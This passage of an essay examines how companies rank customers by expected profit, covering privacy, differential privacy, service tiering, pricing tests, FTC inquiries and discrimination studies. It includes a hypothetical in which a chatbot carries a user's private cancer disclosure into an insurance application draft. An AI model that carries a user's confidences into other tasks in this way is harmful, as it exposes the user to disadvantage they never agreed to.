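A ranking only has to be right on average to make money, so a company can act on weak estimates. In the lotion example, 86% of the buyers are not pregnant, and one can fairly object to saying that the company "knows" who is pregnant. That objection has less force against the argument as a whole, because a customer wrongly placed at the bottom waits just as long as one who belongs there. For this reason, Mühlhoff holds that a prediction can violate predictive privacy even if it is inaccurate.

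Mühlhoff also makes the stronger claim that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a lender has to judge whether an applicant will repay, and a doctor who offers smokers extra screening is also acting on a prediction. Mühlhoff does allow for weighing predictive privacy against the benefits in each case. Regardless, someone can accept that anonymity doesn't prevent a ranking and still think the ranking is justified.

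### Privacy or fairness

Dwork and Mulligan, in *It's Not Privacy, and it's Not Fair*, accept that privacy controls do not stop companies from sorting people, but they think the problem with many classifications is unfairness. Obtaining data with permission does not change whether the resulting categories put someone at a disadvantage. The criticism carries some weight because Cynthia Dwork is one of the inventors of differential privacy.

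If they are right, stronger privacy rules can make matters worse. An auditor can't check whether a value score lowers women's ranking if the company, to protect privacy, has deleted its record of which customers are women. Dwork and Mulligan propose other remedies. Companies could make a standard offer available to everyone, or run test files through a system to see whether seemingly neutral inputs produce biased results. Policymakers and other outsiders could also help define which people count as similar, and the system would then have to treat those people alike.

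"Unfair" seems a better description than "invasive" for a score based only on purchases and returns. A score based on messages is harder to classify, because it can draw on things a customer said for a different purpose.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that privacy harm can occur even when nobody discloses anything. They call a privacy harm "compositional" if each step leading to it is lawful on its own and the harm would not have happened without every one of those steps. Together, the steps must also carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on that person.

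In their hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor talks to a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return, and later asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot remembers the earlier conversation, and its draft refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break without mentioning cancer. The survivor submits the application, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the survivor as a higher risk.

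A customer is in a similar position if their value score falls after they mention chemotherapy to explain a late payment. The match is inexact because KC and colleagues mainly discuss chains in which no single company ever has all the information. Target's pregnancy score fits their account less well, because the information that revealed customers' pregnancies came largely from other people.

### Where the names go in practice

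The simplest case is a company that scores its own account holders. It may strip the names from its training data, but when it uses the model it knows whose account it is scoring, so it doesn't need to reidentify anyone. Removing the names may stop its analysts from reading about people they know, but it doesn't change how the company treats its customers.

A company can also send its messages to an outside vendor, with each customer's name replaced by a random code. The vendor returns a score for each code, and the company matches the codes to its accounts. The vendor doesn't learn who the customers are unless it tries to identify them from the text, which language models now make much easier. This protects customers from the vendor's staff and from anyone who steals the vendor's files. The scores are the same as they would be with the names attached.

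The vendor might also sell the trained model to another company. Mühlhoff notes that the seller could then discard the training data, since the model works without it. The buyer could enter its own customers' data and get scores for people unknown to the seller. Mühlhoff asks whether the people who supplied the training data, or society as a whole, would want others to be able to buy what the model learned from that data.

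A model trained on one company's customers may rank another's badly, because people write differently to a bank than to a phone company. Models can also memorize parts of their training data. KC and colleagues recount that researchers got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce personal contact details word for word. Selling a model can therefore put the people it was trained on at risk of reidentification, though differential privacy can reduce that risk.

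### Scoring a newcomer

A first-time caller or visitor is the hardest customer to score because the company has no history to go on. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) tested how much a company can predict from the traces people leave just by visiting a website and registering. They studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture store between October 2015 and December 2016. The store shipped goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. If a customer still hadn't paid after three reminders, the store passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted it as a default.

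The "digital footprint" consisted of ten simple facts, including the customer's device and operating system, the time of day, the email provider, and whether the customer came from an advertisement or a price comparison site. It also included whether the customer made an error in the email address or wrote their name and street without capital letters.

Default rates varied widely with some of these facts. Among customers with a credit score, 0.94% defaulted overall. The rate was 0.74% for orders from desktop computers and 2.14% for orders from mobile phones. Of the few customers who mistyped their email address, 5.09% defaulted. Combining two facts separated customers further. The default rate was 0.36% for Mac users with an address from T-Online, a relatively expensive provider, and 4.30% for Android users with a Yahoo address, about 12 times as high. Even in the Android and Yahoo group,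 nearly 96% of customers paid.

The footprint alone predicted default with an AUC of 69.6%, compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau score. The version of *On the Rise of FinTechs* published in 2020 describes the two as matching, which is reasonable given the small gap. Together they reached 73.6%, because the footprint contained mostly different information from the credit score.

The most relevant evidence on ranking newcomers comes from 15,591 purchases by people whose credit history was too short for a score. For them the footprint had an AUC of 72.2%, or 68.8% when Berg and colleagues tested the model on customers it had not been trained on. A bank would normally know very little about these people, but the store could rank them about as well as everybody else.

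One of the ten facts was whether the customer's settings blocked tracking of their device and of how they reached the site. The model still covered customers who blocked tracking, because it used the blocking itself as an input.

The study has limits as evidence for the argument. The model predicted default, not profit. The store's customers were not anonymous, since they had registered with their names, addresses and emails. One of the ten facts was whether the email address contained the customer's name, and the store needed the name to check this. But it could have deleted the name immediately afterwards, because the model used only the yes-or-no answer. The store had already turned away customers whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, so the results describe only those it accepted.

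A phone company would have different information about a first-time caller, such as the area code, the time, the reason for the call and the caller's first few sentences. None of the studies described here tested how well these predict profit.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes what a computation outputs. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model. Let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains a particular person's records. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

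Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. When δ is zero, a budget of 0.1 means that one person's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for a budget of 1 and 148 for a budget of 5.

Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each based on a few customers' records. The developer limits how much any one customer's records can affect a step, then adds random noise to it. Over many steps the noise largely cancels out, while the patterns that many customers share remain.

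A simple count shows why a ranking can survive this. Suppose 10,000 customers mentioned a competitor in their messages and 1,200 of them later left. With a budget of 1, the standard method changes the count of leavers by about one on average, so the company might see 1,201 or 1,198. The churn rate is still 12%. If only 2% of other customers leave, the company will still rank anyone who mentions a competitor as six times as likely to leave.

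The guarantee limits how much a person's records can affect the model, but not what the model can predict about that person. Someone whose records were never in the training data is perfectly protected in this sense, because they can't have affected the model, but the company can still score them.

This is what the designers of differential privacy intended. Kenny and colleagues used US census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. Predictions built from differentially private census data appeared to be as accurate as those built from the 2010 census data, which Kenny and colleagues saw as a weakness in the privacy protection. Bun and colleagues replied that the system had worked as it should, because it protected the people who answered the census while preserving the statistical pattern. That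 protection does little for someone who does not want a company to guess their race.

### A private ranking at a telecom company

Tian, Turjeman and Levy (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Fusion*, applied differential privacy to a ranking of customers. A large US telecom company had records on 3.6 million accounts and anonymous satisfaction survey answers from about 8,000 of its customers. It wanted to know how satisfaction was related to churn. Tian and colleagues trained a model on both datasets, connecting them through the facts they shared. The model could then estimate how customers who had never taken the survey would have answered it.

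The researchers measured reidentification with a second survey that asked the same questions but used a personal link to identify each respondent. The model reconstructed each respondent's account data from their survey answers. A respondent counted as reidentified if the reconstruction was closer to their real account than to anybody else's. Without differential privacy, this happened to 1,396 of 20,000 respondents (6.98%). These respondents tended to be unusual customers, and most had also been identifiable in a smaller sample, so collecting more data did little to hide them.

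Tian and colleagues then simulated a campaign to retain valuable customers who were likely to leave. "Campaign lift" here means the campaign's net gain as a share of the customers' revenue over the past year, not top-decile lift. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, stands in for the company's existing approach.

| Model | Privacy budget | Predicted campaign lift | AUC on new customers | Respondents reidentified |
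|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined data | No limit | 1.66% | 94.8% | 6.98% |
| XGBoost | No limit | 1.45% | 85.7% | Not applicable |
| Combined data | 5.0 | 1.46% | 78.9% | None |
| Combined data | 2.0 | 0.84% | 62.3% | None |
| Combined data | 1.0 | 0.84% | 55.5% | None |
| Combined data | 0.25 | 0.65% | 51.5% | None |

With a budget of 5.0, the model kept 88% of the lift and nobody was reidentified. Tian and colleagues present this as a gain for privacy, and it is one for the survey's respondents, but they do not discuss whether customers might object to the ranking itself. It can also be inferred from their figures that the result supports Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument, because if a company can keep most of a campaign's predicted profit without reidentifying anyone, that profit did not depend on reidentification.

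However, this only works with a loose budget. At 1.0, the AUC is 55.5%, not much better than guessing. Strong differential privacy can therefore make a ranking nearly useless, even though it barely changed the simple count above. This is probably because the model had to learn many relationships, some from only 8,000 survey responses, so the noise obscured more of the useful information. A budget of 5.0 stopped reidentification in this test, but its formal guarantee is weak and another attack might do better. The campaign was also hypothetical, and the calculation assumed that every targeted customer would stay.

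In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". The post suggests that companies promote differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models viable, but offers no evidence about their motives. The telecom study gives mixed support to the broader claim that differential privacy enables such models. The model without differential privacy produced the best ranking, so ranking doesn't depend on the technique. But according to Tian and colleagues, the company had previously been unable to combine the survey with its customer records because it could not be sure that respondents would remain anonymous, an obstacle that differential privacy removed.

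## How companies use the rankings

A company can use its customer ranking to charge customers different prices, give discounts or perks to only some of them, serve some faster or better than others (service tiering), or refuse some a return, a purchase or any further business.

The evidence for these uses varies in strength. Some companies, or their software suppliers, have admitted what they do, and outsiders have measured a few practices by testing them. The rest are allegations by critics who never saw a score. Service tiering and selective offers are the best documented uses. Regulators have focused most on pricing, but there is little evidence that companies set prices by value score.

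### Bank grades and "weblining"

In the late 1990s, some US banks were fairly open about grading their customers. BusinessWeek's *Weblining* (2000) describes how employees at Sanwa Bank saw a letter grade on the screen when they entered a customer's name or when the customer's email arrived. If an A customer bounced a check, the bank waived its $20 fee without question. B customers could negotiate, and employees made little effort for C customers, whose accounts earned the bank little.

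First Union, a bank with 16 million customers, used colored lights to show employees how a customer ranked. Its spokeswoman, Donna Smart, described the system in Bank Director's *Sizing Up the Customer* (2011), an article evidently written around 1999. Within 15 seconds of a call reaching the credit card department, the bank's "Einstein" system showed a light next to the caller's name. Green meant the employee could raise the customer's credit limit or lower their fees, yellow meant the customer was marginal, and red meant no extra credit. Smart would not say whether the bank planned to use the lights in other departments. According to BusinessWeek, the ranking factors included minimum balances, account activity and branch visits, and customers with a red light might also pay higher fees for some basic services.

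BusinessWeek called such practices "weblining", after redlining, in which lenders refused to do business in whole neighborhoods. It predicted that companies would soon add data from the web to their rankings, and that customers would not be able to check them for errors. By 2014, Dixon and Gellman had listed about 44 consumer scores.

### Waiting times and call routing

*On Hold for 45 Minutes?* (Safdar, 2018), a Wall Street Journal article about customer lifetime value (CLV), gives the fullest public account of service tiering. Most of the companies Safdar contacted declined to comment on how they scored customers, so much of the detail comes from their suppliers, who know what their software does but have an interest in making it sound powerful.

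Some wireless carriers use a top-rated call center for valuable customers who might leave, according to Safdar, who doesn't name them. Verizon and Sprint declined to explain how they assess customers' value, but a Sprint spokeswoman said that CLV was "one of many ways we guide customer interactions" and that the company routed calls mainly by the reason for the call. She didn't say that customers with low scores wait longer. The article includes no measured waiting times, so the 45 minutes in its headline is only an illustration.

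Four suppliers were more specific about the information they used and the treatment it could lead to.

| Supplier | Information used | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta Global (clients include wireless carriers) | Calls to the call center, visits to a competitor's website, recent searches | Faster responses and free phones for valuable customers who may leave |
| Kustomer (online retailers) | Scores that include CLV | Some retailers answer emails from high scorers sooner |
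| Opera Solutions (airlines, banks, retailers) | Over 5,000 possible signals, including complaints in the past 90 days | Better odds of a seat upgrade, quicker compensation |
| Affinitiv (car dealerships) | Past car purchases, ZIP code, type of credit card, whether the household has a teenager | Loaner cars, better service appointments, invitations to events |

Opera Solutions also computed a second score for how much inconvenience a passenger had suffered from problems such as delays, lost bags and middle seats. Laks Srinivasan, one of its executives, said that a valuable customer who had a real problem and never complained should get compensation sooner than someone who complained and cost the company time and money. An airline can compensate customers who don't complain because it records delays and lost bags. But a customer whose problem isn't in those records has to complain to get anything,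 and complaining can affect the score.

Some later accounts overstate the evidence. Safdar's article included sample scores from a simplified model of a hypothetical clothing retailer. Smart Customer Service's *Are Companies Using 'Customer Scores' to Prioritize Callers for Service?*, a trade article based on Safdar's reporting, describes scores at "the average apparel company" and adds that high scorers get faster service when they call.

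### Scores that use messages and voices

Safdar lists customer-service conversations among the data sources for CLV scores, but in most of the examples companies count the conversations and ignore what people say in them. Zeta Global counts calls, Opera Solutions counts complaints, and some banks count calls to agents and visits to branches.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) found similar data sources when its staff studied firms that sell pricing and customer-sorting tools. Companies can feed these tools data from customer support and call-tracking platforms. Some tools merge all the data about a shopper into one profile, attached to a cookie or an email address, and can then group shoppers by the total revenue a retailer expects from them. A company could therefore buy most of what it needs to base a value score on support conversations, though the FTC's staff did not report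 that any company had done so.

The clearest examples of predictions based on customers' words are still the churn models that Comcast tested and another telecom provider used.

Companies have also used callers' voices to route them by personality. Mattersight, a US firm that the software company NICE bought in 2018, analyzed recorded calls, assigned each caller a personality type and sent their later calls to agents who did well with that type. This matches callers with agents rather than ranking them by profit, but a company that can look up a caller's personality type before answering can also look up a value score.

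AI agents took over more customer service in 2025 and 2026. When they deal with customers in writing, the company doesn't have to transcribe the conversation. The same software can also label the conversation and check the customer's score before making an offer. Companies rarely disclose whether they do this, and a customer who gets a refusal from an AI agent usually can't tell whether everyone would have got the same answer.

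### Offers and discounts

Credit card companies use value scores to decide what to offer people who call to cancel, according to Safdar. At American Express, the criteria include the customer's past spending and relationship with the company. Safdar doesn't say whether this information came from American Express.

A high score does not always bring a better offer. Jerry Jao, the head of Retention Science, a firm that had worked for Target and Procter & Gamble, told Safdar that retailers sometimes withhold discounts from valuable customers until those customers are about to leave. The FTC's staff give the similar example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who may stop shopping there.

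Suppose an order costs $100 and earns the shop a profit of $40, or $15 with a 25% discount. A loyal customer has a 90% chance of buying at full price, so the expected profit is $36. With the discount, it can't exceed $15, even if the customer is certain to buy. An occasional customer has a 10% chance of buying at full price, so the expected profit is $4. If the discount raises that chance to 40%, the expected profit rises to $6. The shop therefore earns the most by sending the coupon only to the occasional customer, who is worth less to it.

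A company that wants to target discounts well therefore needs an estimate of how each customer would respond to one, as well as a value score. For the same reason, one customer can get a shorter wait while another gets a lower price.

### Prices and the 2019 petition

A discount for one customer lowers the price that customer pays, so the difference between a selective offer and personalized pricing is partly in how the price is presented. Critics object most strongly when the listed price seems to vary.

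#REPRESENT's *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019) is a petition that asked the FTC to investigate scoring. #REPRESENT, a project of a California nonprofit called the Consumer Education Foundation, alleged that retailers used customer value scores to decide what each shopper paid. Its main evidence was a test with a browser tool from researchers at Northeastern University. When a shopper searches a store's website, the tool runs the same search from a remote server that has no personal history, then shows both sets of prices.

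On Home Depot's website, 6 of the 24 products on the first page of results for white paint cost more for the petitioners than for the server. *Retailers Are Judging Consumers by Using Secret "Surveillance Scores"* (The Fashion Law, 2019) reports that the site priced five gallons of one Glidden paint at $101 for some shoppers and $119 for others, 18% more. *The 'Surveillance Scores' Companies Use to Rip You Off* (Cameron, 2019) lists a bucket of paint at $59.87 and $62.96, and a box of pens on Walmart's website at $4.15 and $9.69.

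Home Depot denied the allegation. A spokeswoman told Sumagaysay that the company did not use consumer scores to set prices (*FTC urged to probe 'secret surveillance scores' used against shoppers*, 2019). The company told Cameron that visitors to its site see either a national price or the price at their nearest store. Walmart did not respond to either reporter.

Home Depot's explanation could account for the difference in paint prices, because the petitioners and the server may have been in different places as well as having different personal histories. The tool compares only prices. The petitioners would have had to run each search from one location, with and without a personal history, to separate the two explanations. The test measured a price difference, but the claim that a value score caused it remains an allegation.

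The petition similarly lists the clothing retailer ASOS under "discriminatory pricing" without giving an example of the company charging two shoppers different prices. A paper ASOS had published is evidence that it scored shoppers. The paper says the company used more than 100 inputs, and that people who return a lot of items can easily have a negative lifetime value because ASOS doesn't recover its delivery costs.

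### The grocery price test

A later test controlled for location much better. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative produced with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union, examined prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. In September 2025, volunteers on video calls chose the same store for pickup, added the same 18 to 20 products to their carts at the same time, and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied data complete enough to use.

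About 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Safeway in Washington, D.C., had the same corn flakes at $2.99, $3.49 and $3.69. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. Fourteen of the volunteers were sitting together in a conference room, and their results were similar to the other volunteers', so differences in location can't explain the gaps.

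Value scores don't seem to explain the price differences either. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted what people paid, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. The evidence about value scores is weaker than the evidence about demographics, because the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and how often someone has used Instacart is only a rough guide to their value.

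Instacart replied that it had assigned shoppers to prices at random to help retailers learn how sensitive customers in general are to a product's price. It said that neither it nor its partners used personal data to set prices, which is consistent with the researchers' findings. It also rejected their estimate that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. That estimate applies the 7% gap to a whole year's groceries, but if the assignment was random and temporary, the same family would sometimes have got the lower prices.

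Instacart denied personalizing prices but acknowledged that offers could be personalized. It told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotional offers. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Instacart had stopped supporting price tests on individual items.

### The FTC's two inquiries

The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight intermediaries, firms that help other companies set prices or sort customers. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of the eight: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS.

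Together, the six intermediaries had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops, credit card issuers and online casinos. Some of their tools set one price for a group of stores. Others choose promotions for an individual based on what they have clicked on, bought or left in the cart, or change the order of products on the page. In one of the staff's examples, a shopper identified by the software as a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers first. Several intermediaries claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%.

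The findings describe what the tools can do, and some of the intermediaries disputed that their products were designed or used to set individual prices. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the staff paper discusses only hypothetical uses. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against releasing the paper before the study was finished, and later closed the study as chair.

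The FTC then started again with companies that deal directly with the public, ordering nine of them on October 28, 2026, to provide detailed information about personalized pricing (FTC, 2026). *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists them as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The agency wants to know whether loyalty programs or the analysis of personal data make prices vary from person to person, and how companies that use gig workers set each worker's pay.

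When the FTC announced the orders, it said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study. Receiving an order doesn't mean a company personalizes its prices. The companies had 45 days to respond, so their answers were not due until about December 12. Meanwhile, the agency is considering a policy on when undisclosed personalized pricing breaks the law.

### Refusals and dismissals

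Some companies have used rankings to get rid of customers. Paul Rachal, who helped develop banking software at Unisys, suggested to BusinessWeek that getting First Union's red-light customers to take their business elsewhere was more or less the purpose of the ranking.

Weyerhaeuser has made the clearest admission of using rankings to drop customers. At its door factory in Wisconsin, it used ranking software to find which distributors it could do without, then shed about half the factory's customers while doubling orders to more than 800,000 doors a year. Those customers were businesses, but Sprint did something similar to consumers in 2007, when it ended the contracts of about 1,000 people because they called customer service too often. Affinitiv's chief executive told Safdar that scoring also helped car dealerships weed out "grinders", who visit 16 stores to find the lowest price.

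Refusing a return is a milder step, and there is good evidence that stores do it. According to #REPRESENT, 34,000 US stores used a service called The Retail Equation, whose clients included Best Buy, Home Depot and Sephora. The service looks at how often a shopper returns things, how much those things cost, whether there is a receipt, and what else the shopper has bought. It advises the store whether to warn the shopper or refuse the return. The Retail Equation has acknowledged on its website that a refusal doesn't mean the return was fraudulent, only that the shopper's history resembles patterns often associated with fraud or abuse.

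Other firms help retailers decide whether to accept a purchase. Riskified uses browsing behavior, location and transaction data to approve or decline orders. Sift rates people from 1 to 100, using more than 16,000 signals. A Sift spokesperson said that someone flagged for fraud at one client, such as Instacart, might have trouble buying from another, such as the furniture retailer Wayfair.

The petition groups these services with customer value scores, although the services predict fraud or abuse rather than profit. The two overlap most for returns, because an honest shopper who sends back half of what they buy is expensive to serve, and the software may also flag them as suspicious.

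### The case for ranking customers

Companies argue that they have to ration their best service. Skilled agents, seat upgrades and discounts cost money, and a company that gave them to everyone would have to charge more or hire many more people. Richard Rovner, a manager at the software company SAS Institute, told BusinessWeek that offering "the good stuff" to everyone would overload a busy website. Bankers at the time commonly estimated that a third of their customers were profitable, a third marginal and a third unprofitable.

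The banks also reported that ranking worked. Sanwa estimated that concentrating on A customers had raised its customer-service productivity by 14% in a year, and First Union said its software had contributed to an 18% gain over two years. These are the banks' own figures, and they don't show what happened to the lowest-ranked customers. Some companies told Safdar that CLV makes them more willing to spend on a customer now because they expect to earn it back later, so a new customer with a good forecast can benefit before spending much.

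Ranking by profit differs from ranking by wealth. Bank Director gives the example of a rich person who keeps only a deposit account and may be unprofitable, while someone with a moderate income, a mortgage, a car loan and a credit card is profitable. Safdar notes that shopkeepers have always made such judgments about their customers. A model based on purchases may be fairer than a clerk who judges people by their clothes.

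Loyalty programs are the most popular form of differential treatment. Airlines have long given their frequent fliers better service, and many people willingly join such programs. Even a 2025 bill in Congress to ban individualized prices exempted loyalty programs. But in 1999, the supermarket chains Nob Hill Foods and Wild Oats dropped their loyalty cards after customers complained that the discounts were discriminatory.

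Companies have good reason to set priorities when allocating resources, but that doesn't mean they should rank customers by profit. A call center could also answer people in the order they called, or start with the most urgent problems. Loyalty programs do little to justify hidden scores either, since members usually know their status and how to improve it. By contrast, Thomas Johnson, who led the Bank Administration Institute, a banking industry group, told Bank Director that the trick was to "figure out how to triage customers without them knowing about it."

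Companies have some reason to keep their exact scoring formulas secret. If customers knew that browsing a competitor's website could get them a free phone, many would do it just for the phone, and the signal would soon be useless. But a company could keep its formula private and still tell customers that it scores them and what the score affects.

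## When a ranking by profit disadvantages protected groups

A company can rank its customers by expected profit without recording anyone's race, sex or disability, and still give one group much worse service than another. This can happen because other data contains information about these traits, or because of how the company measures profit.

### Intentional discrimination, disparate impact and proxies

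Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A phone company would do this if it set its software to put callers with Hispanic surnames at the back of the queue. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everybody puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even without intent. For example, a company might answer calls in order of past spending when its female customers have spent less on average. Which of these the law forbids depends on the country and the industry.

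A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Someone who wants to discriminate can choose a proxy on purpose, but a model can also end up using one simply because it helps predict the target.

Suppose a company has 800 customers in group A and 200 in group B, and deletes the column that records the group. One district is home to 120 of the B customers (60%) and 40 of the A customers (5%). A customer from that district therefore has a 75% chance of being in group B, compared with 20% for a customer picked at random. If customers there have brought in less profit, the model will lower the district's scores, which affects most of group B but few people in group A.

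Deleting the district as well may not help, because the nearest branch or the average local house price contains much the same information. Names are also informative, and one study predicted voters' race from their surnames and where they lived.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 study by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh in which listeners identified a speaker's race from a single word more often than chance. In the same study, one man phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he spoke African American or Chicano English than when he spoke standard American English. Transcribing a call removes the accent but keeps the grammar and vocabulary, so a model that reads transcripts can still respond to dialect.

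Ascarza and Israeli (2022) argue in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)* that deleting protected traits often makes discrimination harder to detect and sometimes increases it. Deletion can increase discrimination when the same behavior means different things in different groups. Suppose customers in group A phone mainly when they are about to leave, while those in group B phone because the website isn't in their language. A model given each customer's group can learn to ignore B's calls, but a model without that information has to apply one rule to everybody and will overestimate how many B customers are about to leave.

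### Comparing outcomes by group

The simplest test for disparate impact is to count how many people in each group receive each outcome, regardless of the model's inputs. For example, the same company might give priority service to the 300 customers with the highest scores.

| Group | Customers | Get priority service | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 272 | 34% |
| B | 200 | 28 | 14% |

B customers get priority service about two-fifths as often as A customers (14% versus 34%, a ratio of 0.41). Chance can't plausibly explain this, because a random draw of 300 customers would include about 60 from group B and would practically never include as few as 28.

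The ratio doesn't show the cause, though. Somebody may have lowered B's scores deliberately, the model may underestimate what B customers will spend, or most B customers may have joined last year and not bought much yet. The ratio also doesn't measure the harm, which is small if priority service saves a minute on the phone and larger if it saves 40. And the ratio would change if the company gave priority to the top 100 or the top 600 customers instead.

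To narrow down the cause, the company can compare how much profit it later made from A and B customers who had the same score. If the B customers were more profitable, the model was underestimating them. If both groups were equally profitable, the score predicts profit equally well for both, and the remaining question is whether profit is a fair thing to predict.

### How an accurate score can be unfair

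In a second example, every customer brings in $100 a year before support costs. Calls from an A customer cost the company $30 a year. Calls from a B customer cost $70, because nobody on the staff speaks B's language and the calls take more than twice as long. The measured profit is $70 from each A customer and $30 from each B customer.

A model that predicted these profits perfectly would pass any test of accuracy, and it would rank every A customer above every B customer. The B customers pay as much as the A customers and may have the same problems with the product, but there is a $40 gap in profit because of whom the company hired.

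With 200 B customers, the gap adds up to $8,000 a year. If the company could cut the cost of its calls with group B to $30 a customer by spending less than $8,000 a year on staff who speak the language, it would make money. A value score hides this opportunity because it attributes the $40 to the customer. A company that sees only the score may conclude that group B isn't worth serving well, even if hiring those staff would be more profitable.

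Some differences in cost don't depend on whom the company employs. For example, it is expensive to deliver to a customer who lives on a remote island. But the target in the billing records combines both kinds of cost, and a model can't separate them unless someone records why each call took so long.

### Health costs as a target

The best evidence that a target can create bias comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programs that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access to the inputs, target and scores of a commercial system in use, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered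 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. It did not use race as an input. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

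The score was badly biased as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the program automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to Black patients' distrust of doctors, and to how doctors treat them. To estimate the effect of the bias, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

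They then trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

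Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find. Their performance differed only modestly, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from one model to another. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

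Doctors saw patients' records before deciding whom to enroll, so they could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Having a person review customers' value scores might also correct very little.

The parallel with customer scores is close but imperfect. Both scores take their target from a company's accounts, which reflect how an institution has treated people as well as what those people are like. But the hospital was using cost as a stand-in for illness, so the biased score didn't measure what the hospital wanted to know. A company that ranks customers by profit wants profit, and the score in the language example measures it accurately. Anyone who objects to that score has to argue that the company should have other goals as well as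 profit.

### Mortgage prices that risk does not explain

Research on US mortgages has examined whether lenders earn more from minority borrowers for reasons unrelated to risk. This is normally hard to test, because a lender can reply that the borrower was riskier in some way the researchers couldn't see. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by studying loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default and publish what they charge for it. If two borrowers fall into the same risk category but pay different interest rates, the lender can't attribute the difference to default risk, because it no longer bears that risk.

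Latino and Black borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the difference at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for loans to buy a home and 3.6 for refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, that adds about $237 in first-year interest for a purchase and $108 for a refinance. Few borrowers would notice the difference, but the published version estimates that it costs minority borrowers over $450 million a year in total. An early draft put the total at $765 million.

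Algorithms had mixed effects. Online lenders charged minority borrowers about as much extra as traditional lenders did on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but a smaller extra amount on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The 2019 version estimates that discrimination led lenders to reject at least 740,000 minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but it found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals. This is evidence in favor of automated scoring, which doesn't involve face-to-face contact with applicants.

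An algorithm may charge minority borrowers more for reasons other than risk. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders may charge more where they have less competition, or to people who are less likely to shop around. A borrower who accepts the first offer is more profitable, so a score based on profit would rank that person near the top. Minority customers can therefore lose out when they are ranked as highly profitable, as well as when they are ranked as unprofitable. Bartlett and colleagues observed loan prices, not the lenders' models, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

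### Dialect and language models

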